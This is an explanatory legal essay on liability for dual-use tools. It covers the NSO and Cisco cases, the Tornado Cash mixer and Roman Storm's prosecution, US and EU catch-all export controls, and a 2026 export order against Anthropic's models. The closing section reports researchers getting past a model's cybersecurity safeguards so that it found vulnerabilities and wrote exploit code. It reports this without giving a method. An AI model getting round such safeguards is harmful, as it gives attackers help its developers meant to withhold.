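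Natalia Krapiva of Access Now, the digital rights group that led the brief on appeal, told Smalley that demanding such details would lead to "complete impunity" for spyware makers. This difficulty is real and had arisen before, when Apple dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 to avoid exposing security information. But a judge can hardly fine a company based on technical conclusions that the company cannot test. Courts sometimes let only the other side's lawyers and outside experts see sensitive evidence, which would reduce the risk of a leak but not remove it.

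### Liability for one's own acts and for helping others

Hamilton held NSO liable for its own acts against WhatsApp. The Falun Gong plaintiffs didn't claim that anyone at Cisco had arrested or tortured them, so they needed a law that makes helpers liable. The Supreme Court held that neither statute does. The outcomes are therefore a poor measure of relative blame. If the complaint is true, Cisco knowingly assisted a campaign of torture, which is far worse than misusing a messaging company's servers. Yet Cisco owes the plaintiffs nothing under either statute, while NSO owes WhatsApp about $4.4 million.

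Small changes to the facts could have reversed the results. If NSO had given its customers a copy of Pegasus to run on their own computers, through WhatsApp accounts they had opened themselves, WhatsApp would probably have had to show that NSO was responsible for helping its customers carry out the attacks. NSO might still have been liable for testing the program on WhatsApp's servers. And if Cisco's engineers in California had broken into email accounts whenever the Chinese police sent them a name, the owners might have had a direct claim against Cisco under American hacking law, much like WhatsApp's claim against NSO.

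The law can therefore favour a supplier that hands over a dangerous tool and has no further involvement. NSO's continuing role helped to make it liable, but also allowed it to disconnect customers who abused Pegasus. A rule on aiding and abetting that considered customisation and knowledge, like the Ninth Circuit's, would reduce the advantage of ending involvement after delivery, because a supplier could still be liable based on what it knew when it built and delivered the tool.

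Suing a supplier over its own acts may still not help the people who were spied on. Journalists and other staff of El Faro, a Central American news organisation, sued NSO in California after they were attacked with Pegasus. The trial court dismissed their suit in 2024 because it thought the dispute belonged in another country. An appeals court set aside that decision, but the trial court dismissed the suit again on 30 September 2026, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*. The institute, which represents the journalists, plans another appeal.

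## The Tornado Cash software and the trial of its developer

Tornado Cash is a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from. In 2020 its developers gave up all control over the code that handles users' money, but they kept running a website for it and building services around it. The US Treasury sanctioned the code itself, but a court later ruled that the Treasury had no power to do so. Prosecutors charged two of the developers with conspiracy, and in August 2025 a jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, on one of three counts.

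### How the mixer works

Tornado Cash runs on Ethereum, a network that keeps a public record, or blockchain, of every payment in its currency, Ether, including the amount and the addresses of the sender and recipient. An address carries no name, but anyone who connects it to a person can follow that person's other payments. Judge Willett's opinion in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the appeal about the sanctions, describes people with good reasons to keep their payments from being traced. One wanted to donate to Ukraine's war effort without Russian hackers tracing the gift. Another had learned that someone had linked his cryptocurrency to his physical address.

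A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain that runs automatically when someone sends it money or an instruction. Tornado Cash's main smart contracts are pools, each of which accepts one fixed amount. The user supplies the amount, by choosing a pool, and the address that will receive the money:

1. The user sends 100 Ether, say, to the 100-Ether pool and gets a secret key.
2. Other people deposit the same amount.
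3. The user later presents proof of the key and names a new address. The pool checks the proof, which does not reveal the original deposit, and pays 100 Ether to that address.

The blockchain still shows every deposit and withdrawal, but not which deposit matches which withdrawal. If only one person has used the pool, the link is obvious. With five equal deposits, an observer has a one-in-five chance of guessing correctly, and with 1,000, a one-in-1,000 chance, unless other information, such as timing, reveals the link.

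Honest users therefore help to hide criminals, because every honest deposit in a pool makes a stolen one harder to trace. By contrast, a nurse who used Lauria's answering service did not make it more useful to a prostitute. Thieves value this concealment highly. According to Willett, nearly a quarter of the money sent to mixing services of all kinds in 2022 had ties to money laundering. North Korea sent 21% of its stolen cryptocurrency through mixers in 2019 and more than 65% in 2021.

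### What the developers gave up and what they kept

Storm, Roman Semenov, Alexey Pertsev and others put the first contracts on Ethereum in 2019. At first they could change the pools. In 2020 they held a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants, which made at least 20 contracts, including the pools, unchangeable. Since then nobody has been able to remove a pool or turn a user away.

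Withdrawals still posed a practical problem, because Ethereum charges a fee for each one and a new address has no Ether to pay it. If the user sends some from an old address, the public record shows the connection. The developers solved this with *relayers*, third parties who pay the fee and deduct it, along with a charge of their own, from the withdrawal. They also created a registry of relayers, which usually takes a further fee. In Willett's simplified example, each of these three fees is 1 Ether, so a user who deposited 100 receives 97.

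The registry's fee goes to people who have locked TORN, a token the developers created, in a voting contract. Relayers must also stake TORN to join the registry. Voters can change optional features such as these, but they cannot change the pools, and users can withdraw without a relayer.

Prosecutors alleged that Storm and Semenov controlled the Tornado Cash website and paid for its hosting until their indictment, according to Crowell & Moring's *Tornado Cash Charges Set Stage for Clash Over Control*. Nobody needed the website to use the pools, but it made using them considerably easier.

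Giving up control can also hurt honest users. Abrams (2026) reported in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that on 6 December 2026 the Ethereum Foundation warned that someone with today's computers could attack a cryptographic system used by Tornado Cash and similar privacy applications. It urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their money. The developers of an ordinary service would repair it, but nobody can repair these pools, and publishing a model's weights is just as hard to undo.

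### Sanctions on code that nobody owns

In August 2022 the Treasury put the Tornado Cash website and 37 of its smart contracts on the sanctions list, citing North Korea's use of them to launder stolen cryptocurrency. Americans could still work with the published code but could no longer use it to move money. Six users sued. The trial court sided with the Treasury, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision on 26 November 2024.

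The Treasury had relied mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Willett reasoned that property must be capable of being owned and that ownership requires at least some control, typically including the right to keep others out, but nobody had such control over the pools.

The Treasury argued that its own definition of property included contracts and services of any kind. Willett replied that a contract needs two parties, and a user who deposits money in a pool is dealing only with software. The trial judge had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin, but no one can shut down the pools the way an owner can unplug a vending machine. Services involve human effort, and Willett thought the code was better described as a tool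 for providing a service.

He also pointed out that the sanctions had not locked the North Korean hackers out of the pools. This is true, but sanctions could still hinder the hackers by driving away honest users whose deposits helped hide the hackers' own.

The ruling is narrow. Willett acknowledged the "real-world downsides" of leaving uncontrollable technology beyond the reach of sanctions and left the remedy to Congress. The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an organisation that the Treasury could sanction. Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* reports that the Treasury later stressed this limit. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* points out that the court's reasoning also does not seem to protect networks whose operators keep some control.

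Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that developers who keep the power to upgrade their contracts may expose those contracts to sanctions. This gives developers a reason to give up that power, even though they need it to repair a flaw or shut out a thief.

The Treasury lifted the sanctions on Tornado Cash on 21 March 2025, citing "novel legal and policy issues" raised by using sanctions against this kind of technology (Steptoe, *Weekly Sanctions Update*, 2025). It kept its separate sanctions on Semenov (DeFi Education Fund, *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*). The Fifth Circuit's objection to sanctioning ownerless code does not apply to a person. The Treasury had listed Semenov in August 2023 for promoting the service and making it more anonymous after he learned that North Korean hackers were using it (Willkie,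 2025).

### The case against Roman Storm

In August 2023, prosecutors in New York charged Storm and Semenov with conspiring to launder money, run an unlicensed money-transmitting business and violate sanctions on North Korea. Only Storm has stood trial in New York. The law firm Mayer Brown reports that Semenov is wanted, and that a Dutch court convicted Pertsev in May 2024 and sentenced him to 64 months in prison.

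At Storm's trial in July 2025, the two sides agreed that he had not laundered money himself, that he had learned criminals were using Tornado Cash, and that some of its use was lawful. They disagreed about whether he was a willing participant in the crimes.

Prosecutors said more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds had passed through the service, and that Storm kept running and promoting it after he learned this. The indictment quoted messages in which the founders admitted knowing that cybercriminals used it. According to DLA Piper (2023), they had considered adding checks against money laundering and decided not to. The defence answered that most of the money had no link to crime, and that building a neutral tool is not a crime, even if the developer knows some people will misuse it. The defence also said the developers had tried to block users in certain places and had discussed ways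 to block others.

The dispute about control was over which parts of Tornado Cash to consider. Storm's lawyers focused on the pools, which ran by themselves and never gave him custody of users' money. Prosecutors treated the pools, the website and the relayer system as a single service that the founders ran.

According to *U.S. v. Storm* (2026), an update from the DeFi Education Fund, which supports Storm's side, prosecutors said that the founders had made more than $12 million, while the defence denied that Storm had profited from other people's use of the software. But the founders could have profited without any customer paying them directly, because relayers had to hold TORN tokens and more business could raise the tokens' price. They stood to gain as much from an honest customer as from a thief, whereas the morphine seller in *Direct Sales* profited from the illegal trade itself.

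On 6 August 2025 the jury convicted Storm of the money-transmitting conspiracy but could not agree on the money laundering and sanctions counts. The part of the statute that the jury applied concerns running a business that transmits money the defendant knows comes from crime, or money intended to support crime, rather than missing paperwork. It requires knowledge, so the jurors did not have to find that Storm wanted the thieves to succeed. The conspiracy charge also required an agreement, but an agreement among the founders to run such a business would be enough. The defence's argument that Storm never agreed to anything with the hackers is stronger against the laundering and sanctions charges. This may explain the split verdict, though American juries do not give reasons.

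Storm's conviction could still be overturned. He asked the trial judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to set it aside for lack of evidence, and she heard arguments on 9 April 2026. She had still not ruled in late August, when she scheduled a retrial on the undecided counts for 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). The conviction carries up to five years in prison, and the undecided counts together carry up to 40.

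### Publishing code and running a business

At the April hearing, Storm's lawyers argued that upholding the conviction would make it a crime to publish decentralised software, violating the constitutional right to free speech. Prosecutors replied that Storm had facilitated money laundering and profited from it, according to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid*.

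If Storm had published the pools, given up control of them in 2020 and done nothing more, most of the evidence about control and profit would not exist, and he could not have acted on anything he later learned about thieves. If a stranger had written the pools and Storm had only run the website, promoted it and set up the relayer system, most of the prosecution's case would remain. The free-speech argument is therefore a good defence of publishing the pools, but not of what Storm allegedly did afterwards.

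It is harder to say whether that business transmitted money. An article in Lawfare argues that the prosecution is legally sound because a relayer, which processes withdrawals for a fee, is "clearly a money transmitter". But as Willett explained in the sanctions case, relayers never hold the user's Ether, because the contract sends it only to the address the user named. Failla has called the money-transmitting count "perhaps the most interesting" of the legal issues. Storm complains of a double standard because Chainalysis, which helped the government build its case, ran a relayer in 2022 to earn fees. If the Lawfare article is right about relayers, Chainalysis was transmitting money too, though its criminal liability would also depend on what it knew.

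Two recent appeals are of limited help. In September 2026 another federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who operated a mixer called Bitcoin Fog, but according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, the ruling concerned where the trial took place and the reliability of the forensic evidence. Storm's lawyers have cited *Cox*, in which an internet provider was not liable merely because it knew about its customers' piracy. That civil copyright ruling may support Storm's arguments about intent on the laundering and sanctions counts, but Congress has made knowledge of the money's origin part of the crime charged in the money-transmitting count.

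Whatever the courts decide, Storm's responsibility depends partly on what he could have done once he knew about the thefts. Screening withdrawals would have been useless, because by then the pool has hidden where the money came from. He could have had the website check each depositor's address against lists of known thefts, but a skilled thief could have bypassed the website and used the pools directly. Closing the website might have hindered such a thief more, because fewer honest people would have used the pools and stolen money would have been easier to trace, but those people would have lost a useful service.

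The best time to add a check was before the ceremony in 2020. A fixed list of stolen funds would soon have been out of date, and an updatable one would have left somebody in charge, which the developers wanted to avoid. They were entitled to value privacy that no official could switch off. But they could have foreseen that their decision would leave them unable to stop thieves, so that inability is a weak excuse for everything that followed.

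### The Justice Department's promises and the bills in Congress

In a memo in April 2025, before the trial, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche told prosecutors to stop pursuing mixing services over what their users did. Mayer Brown quotes his statement that the Justice Department "is not a digital assets regulator" and his promise not to charge regulatory violations such as unlicensed money transmitting. Storm's trial went ahead because that promise covered only failures to register or obtain a licence. Prosecutors dropped that part of the charge in May and relied on the part about knowingly transmitting criminal money.

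Two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the department's Criminal Division, told an industry meeting that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. He also said the department would not approve new charges under the provision used against Storm where software is truly decentralised, only automates transactions between users, and does not give the accused custody and control of users' assets. This did not end Storm's case, because the policy covered only new charges, and in March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry him on the laundering and sanctions counts. A later administration could withdraw the policy.

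A statute would be more durable. In July 2025 the House of Representatives passed the CLARITY Act, a broad bill on digital assets that included a version of an older proposal, the Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act. Under that provision, developers who cannot control users' assets would not count as money transmitters. The bill went to the Senate, where Republican Cynthia Lummis and Democrat Ron Wyden introduced a separate version of the provision in January 2026.

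The proposed test would let developers know before they release anything whether they would be money transmitters, and it would protect someone who only publishes code. But it depends on control over the money, and a developer without that control can still control a website, a fee system and the advertising. Such a developer could know about large thefts, decline to add a check on deposits that would take little effort, and still not be a money transmitter. Prosecutors would have to rely on other charges, such as money laundering, on which Storm's jury could not agree.

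## Export controls that depend on the end use

Exporters have to judge what they know about a buyer before the goods leave the country, whereas Roman Storm's jury had to decide what he had known about the thefts years after they happened. Under a catch-all clause, a company needs a government licence to ship an ordinary product if it learns that the customer wants it for a weapons programme. Shipping without a licence is an offence even if nobody builds the weapon.

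### Lists and what they leave out

Most export controls start from a list. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) oversees exports of commercial goods, software and technology that could also serve military purposes. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) describes the bureau's Commerce Control List, on which each entry has a classification number. An exporter compares the product with the entry's technical description, then checks whether products under that entry need a licence for the destination country.

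For AI chips, the main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which an engineer can calculate without knowing anything about the buyer. TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, above the list's main threshold of 4,800.

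But a weapons programme also needs pumps, valves, machine tools and computers that factories and universities buy every day. Listing them all would force thousands of harmless exporters to apply for licences. In the 1980s Iraq bought Western industrial equipment for its weapons programmes, some of it too ordinary to appear on any list. President George H. W. Bush's administration responded in 1990 with the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* still give its initials, EPCI, as another name for catch-all controls. These controls are in part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations and, as Cremean notes, apply to American products that are not on the list.

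### Prohibited uses and users

Some clauses in part 744 concern what the buyer will do with the item. They cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, nuclear propulsion for foreign ships, military intelligence in certain countries, and some supercomputers and chip factories. The missile clause, in eCFR's *Restrictions on certain rocket systems*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations, is a good example. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that someone will use the item to design, make, operate or repair:

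- rockets or drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres, in or by a country on a list of missile concerns;
- rockets or drones of any range, almost anywhere in the world, for delivering chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; or
- any rockets or drones in or by a country on that list, if the exporter can't determine their range or whether they will carry such weapons.

Under the third rule, an exporter that knows the buyer is building a rocket must apply for a licence even if it doesn't know which kind. BIS then considers the end use, the importing country's record and any guarantees from the buyer, and refuses the licence if the export would contribute materially to the spread of such weapons.

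Other clauses concern the buyer's identity. The Bureau of Industry and Security publishes an Entity List of foreign companies, institutes and people who need special scrutiny, and exporters need a licence to send them specified items, often all items. Its *Control Policy* (2024) also provides for an Unverified List of parties that officials have been unable to check. Looking up a buyer's name is much easier than judging how the buyer will use the item, although a buyer can use a front company.

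### What counts as knowledge

In export law, "knowledge" has a wider meaning than in ordinary speech. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines knowledge of a circumstance to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided learning others. Lawyers call deliberate avoidance wilful blindness. According to Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog, the high-probability standard has been in the export rules since 1996 and in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act since 1988. Under that Act, it helps prosecutors pursue companies that pay bribes through agents.

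The *Model Penal Code* requires practical certainty about future results, but export law requires only awareness of a high probability. This matters because an exporter usually has to judge what the buyer will do. A company that carelessly fails to notice a risk doesn't have knowledge under the export-law definition, because it isn't aware of the probability.

The missile clause also refers to a particular item. Suppose a company sells 10,000 servers abroad and expects about ten of them to end up in missile work. Some almost certainly will, but the chance for any one server is 0.1%, which is not a high probability. As the clause is worded, the company needs no licence until it learns something about a particular sale. The port scanner's developer had a general awareness that some users would misuse the product, and that kind of awareness is not enough to trigger the licence requirement.

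BIS calls the warning signs in a transaction "red flags". Export Law Blog (2006) gives the example of a bakery in Addis Ababa that orders supercomputers. The official guidance lists red flags such as a customer who won't explain what a product is for, offers cash for something very expensive, refuses routine installation or training, or names a freight company as the final destination. Lists for particular industries have grown too. One rule on chip exports added eight red flags, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

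An exporter has to look into a red flag before shipping, even though the flag does not prove anything. If a serious concern remains, the exporter should apply for a licence or give up the sale. Without a red flag, the guidance generally lets an exporter rely on what the customer says. It does not let a company "self-blind", for example by telling its sales staff to stop customers from mentioning their plans.

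### Official letters, help from Americans and published software

BIS can also require one company to get a licence by sending it an "is-informed" letter, which states that a specified export carries an unacceptable risk of ending up in a prohibited use. Under the missile clause, an official can give the notice orally but must follow it with a signed notice within two working days. If the goods are already on their way, the exporter must stop the transaction until it has a licence, according to a reprint of the rules in GlobalSpec's *Control Policy* (2023). In August 2022 the government used such a letter to require Nvidia to get licences before selling its A100 and H100 chips to China, several weeks before it published a general rule. A letter binds a company even if it doesn't know of any weapons project, though a company that does know of one isn't excused because it never received a letter.

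Part 744 also restricts what Americans do, whatever goods they work with. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 directs the president to control the activities of "U.S. persons" connected with weapons of mass destruction, missiles and foreign military intelligence. The term covers American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone in the United States. An American engineer who goes abroad to repair a Japanese computer for a foreign missile programme may need a licence, even though no American product crosses a border.

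The regulations generally don't cover published software, meaning software made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, for example on an open website. Exceptions include some encryption software and files for 3D-printing guns. Because the end-use clauses cover only items subject to the regulations, the developer of a flight-simulation program can post it publicly even if a missile laboratory will probably download it. If the developer keeps the program private and emails it to that laboratory, the missile clause applies. An American who helps the laboratory use the public version may still need a licence, because the regulations treat that help as a separate activity.

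This exclusion is reasonable because a licence for one recipient makes little sense when everyone can have the file, and restrictions on publishing would raise questions of free speech. But the exclusion also gives a developer more freedom to publish a dangerous program for everyone than to sell it to one suspicious customer.

### The European rules

Regulation 2021/821, the European Union's main law on dual-use exports, treats exporters differently depending on how they learned of the danger. Article 4 applies to unlisted items that may contribute to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or to missiles that can deliver them. It also applies to unlisted items that may be for military use in countries under an arms embargo, or for use as parts in military goods that were illegally exported from the EU.

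- If the national authority *informs* the exporter that the items are or may be intended for one of these uses, the exporter needs an authorisation.
- If the exporter is itself *aware* that they are intended for one, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require an authorisation.
- If the exporter only has grounds for *suspecting* such a use, it needs an authorisation where its own country has chosen to adopt that rule.

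Article 5 applies the same three steps to unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. The items must be specially designed to monitor people covertly through data from information and telecommunication systems. The article ties an exporter's awareness to its "due diligence findings", which implies that sellers of these products investigate their buyers.

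Under this definition, Cisco's alleged library of Falun Gong "signatures" for the Golden Shield might qualify, but a standard router in the same system would not, even if the police used it every day. A European company that knew what its customer planned would have had to notify the authorities about the library, but Article 5 would not have required it to notify them about the router.

### A server for a university

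Suppose a company sells a $30,000 server to a university's engineering faculty. The server is not on any list. The university is not on the Entity List, but its country is on the American list of missile concerns. The stated purpose on the order form is teaching and research in fluid dynamics. Fluid dynamics is useful for missiles, but also for pumps, cars and weather forecasts, so this purpose is not a red flag in itself.

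A week before the server ships, an engineer at the faculty emails the sales team to ask whether it is fast enough for "the design of our missile, range 600 km". The table compares this email with other things the company might learn before shipping.

| What the seller learns | Seller in the United States | Seller in the European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The faculty wants the server for teaching and research | May ship without a licence | May ship without an authorisation |
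| The faculty refuses free installation and wants delivery to a freight company | Must resolve the red flags before shipping | Needs an authorisation if grounds for suspicion remain and national law covers suspicion |
| The email mentions the 600-kilometre missile | Must get a licence or cancel | Must notify the authority, which decides |
| Officials tell the seller that this sale is too risky | Must get a licence or cancel | Must get an authorisation or cancel |

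The third row assumes that the missile could carry a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. If it couldn't, the European seller would have to consider whether the country was under an arms embargo. The American seller doesn't need to know about the warhead, because the range and the country are enough. If the email had said only "our missile", the American seller could ask for details, but it would still need a licence if the answer was too vague to determine the range.

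The American seller's duty to get a licence arises when it learns of the missile project, if it hasn't yet shipped the server. The faculty's secret plans created no duty for a seller who had no sign of them, and neither did signing the contract. The seller can't defend itself by saying it didn't care about the missile, because knowing about the project is enough to create the duty.

Now suppose the email arrives a month after delivery. The export was lawful, because the missile clause depends on what the seller knew at the time of export, and the seller doesn't have to get the server back. But sending a replacement part would be a new export, and the seller would now know about the missile work. If the seller's American staff helped to set up the missile simulations, they could also break the rule on support. If the university gave the server to a missile institute in the same country, that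 would be an "in-country transfer", and the university itself could need a licence for it.

### Chips that stay in another country

A missile designer can also rent time on someone else's computer. In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to its export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. BIS took a similar view of foreign users who worked with software on an American server but could not download it. A Chinese company that couldn't import advanced chips could therefore rent them in a third country. The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models raised the question of whether export rules cover remote use of hosted AI.

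On 13 May 2025 BIS explained how the catch-all clauses could still apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) lists three activities that may need a licence:

1. supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider, knowing that it will use them to train AI models for companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo;
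2. transferring chips that a cloud provider already has, with the same knowledge; and
3. as a U.S. person, providing any support or service, knowing that it will be used for or may assist such training.

In each case the supplier must also know that the *model* will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS added that it could put a foreign company on the Entity List for training such models, even if the company had broken no export rule.

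That second piece of knowledge is hard to prove. A data centre that rents chips to a Chinese technology company may see how many chips the company uses and for how long. But the company can train a general model there and sell it to an intelligence service a year later, and there may be no military plan to know about during training.

BIS dealt with this in November 2026 by changing what the supplier has to know. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the new rule, explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. The threshold for "significant" is a combined TPP of 12,000,000. The exporter doesn't have to know what the customer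 will do with the computing power, though there is an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

The limit is about 760 H100 chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, which have about the same TPP each, so that project used nearly three times the limit. Linked data centres count together. A site that rents 600 H100s to a Chinese company is below the limit, with a total TPP of about 9.5 million, but if it shares the work with a second site that provides another 200, the total rises to about 12.6 million, which is over the limit.

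The duty can also arise after delivery, unlike the seller's in the server example. If a data centre bought its chips lawfully and later starts to provide more than the limit to Chinese companies, its owner or operator needs a licence for that change of use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets the following timetable for the rule, which is already in force but which officials may revise after hearing comments:

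- The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Certain shipments already on their way have a further 30 days.
- The public can comment until 19 January 2027.
- Data centres that were already providing more than the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. The same rule formally repealed BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which had put the weights of certain advanced closed models on the control list but which BIS never enforced. Those weights are no longer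 listed, but a company that sends unpublished weights abroad must still consider the catch-all clauses.

The new rule's test is much closer to a list, although BIS calls the rule an end-use control. A data centre can count chips and look up a customer's parent company more reliably than it can predict military use. But this clearer test also restricts many harmless projects. For example, a Chinese hospital group training a model to read scans would count towards the limit, although BIS reviews applications case by case and could approve the project. Since January 2026 it has also reviewed some direct sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

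### Objections to the knowledge test

Exporters have long complained that they can't tell when they legally "know" something. Export Law Blog criticised a charge against a company called Amplifier Research, arguing that the definition of knowledge doesn't specify when a company acquires it, or whether everything each employee knows counts. GW Thompson Law asks whether an outside tip-off is enough to establish knowledge if the recipient may never have read it. In the server example, the missile email might have gone to a junior salesperson on holiday or to a spam folder.

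The definition gives a partial answer. A company that leaves the email unopened because it fears what the message contains is wilfully avoiding the facts, but one whose filter deletes it by accident is not. BIS warns in its guidance that a firm can be liable for what an employee knows. That can be fair even when head office has heard nothing, because a company could otherwise protect itself by keeping its sales staff quiet. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design tools, agreed to plead guilty over sales to a Chinese military university on the Entity List. Staff in China knew who the customer was and used another name for it in English.

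In 2004, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to make the test more precise. *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* proposed replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not" and asking what a reasonable person would have concluded. It also proposed raising the number of red flags from 12 to 23 and protecting exporters who reported and resolved them. BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days.

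BIS presented the new definition as a clarification, but many of the 18 comments it received described it as a real change (Federal Register, 2006). That was true at least of the reasonable-person test, which would have made a merely careless exporter liable. Several commenters predicted that few firms would use the promised protection, because applying for a licence might be quicker. BIS withdrew the whole proposal in October 2006, and the old definition is still in force. A percentage would not have helped much, since a seller can rarely say whether the chance of misuse is 40% or 60%. A quick official answer about a doubtful sale would be more useful.

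Checking customers also costs money. BIS replied in 2004 that the inquiry only has to be reasonable for the company making it. A manufacturer that builds equipment to order for an industry it knows well may have to ask more than a distributor of standard goods. BIS found that only 149 businesses had applied in 2003 for licences that depended on knowledge. This suggests that the clauses seldom interrupt ordinary trade, though some exporters may have ignored them.

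The November 2026 rule is more demanding because chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres must check for direct and indirect ownership by companies in the restricted countries. That seems reasonable for a data centre with 760 H100s, which would have cost roughly $20 million new, but it would be excessive for the seller of a single server. The 90-day deadline is easier to criticise because data centres had relied on official advice from 2009 and 2014. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's new statements about the legality of the data centres' past arrangements contestable.

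Any rule about what happens abroad is hard to enforce. In the 2003 financial year, BIS reported 21 criminal convictions, 34 administrative settlements and three withdrawals of export privileges for export violations of every kind. Those figures are old. The more recent Cadence case ended in penalties of about $140 million, but the plea came ten years after the sales began in 2015. Cremean doubts that even efficient controls on AI hardware bring more than limited benefits and thinks many controls on software would be ineffective. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department has lately put more emphasis on enforcement and engaged less with industry. That is a poor combination when the rules depend on judgement, because honest companies need advice about doubtful sales more than they need the threat of a fine.

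A buyer who lies well can still get around a catch-all clause. If the engineering faculty had never mentioned its missile and had answered every question convincingly, the seller would not have known about the missile and could have shipped the server lawfully. For this reason, the clauses don't rely on exporters alone. Officials with intelligence about the faculty could still have stopped the sale with a letter.

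## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent an is-informed letter to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could access two models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic couldn't tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. The model it had offered to the general public stayed off for 18 days.

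### From the release to the shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check users' requests. If a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards on Mythos 5 and gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Anthropic offered both models through hosted access.

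The order followed a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers got around some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government then learned of the report.

The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It required "an individually-validated license" before any export of the models, including access for a foreign person "wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government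 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the shutdown that evening. Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models, was among those that lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

### How serious the bypass was

Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary. David Sacks, who had been the White House's AI adviser, publicly gave the administration's side, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had demonstrated the bypass, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw Fable, and that Anthropic had refused. He described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and the order as a reluctant last resort.

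Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that were already known. It later found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the same demonstration, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that an American export order cannot restrict. The company argued that no developer can make perfect safeguards, so treating any narrow bypass as grounds for withdrawal would stop nearly all new releases. Dawn reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic's position in an open letter.

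If Anthropic's tests are right, the order denied attackers very little, because they could have got the same help elsewhere. But those tests covered only what one bypass produced, and officials could reasonably worry about the next one, since only the safeguards kept Fable's users from using the abilities of Mythos. Before the launch, outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of harmful uses. The British institute, however, had made some progress towards one in a brief test.

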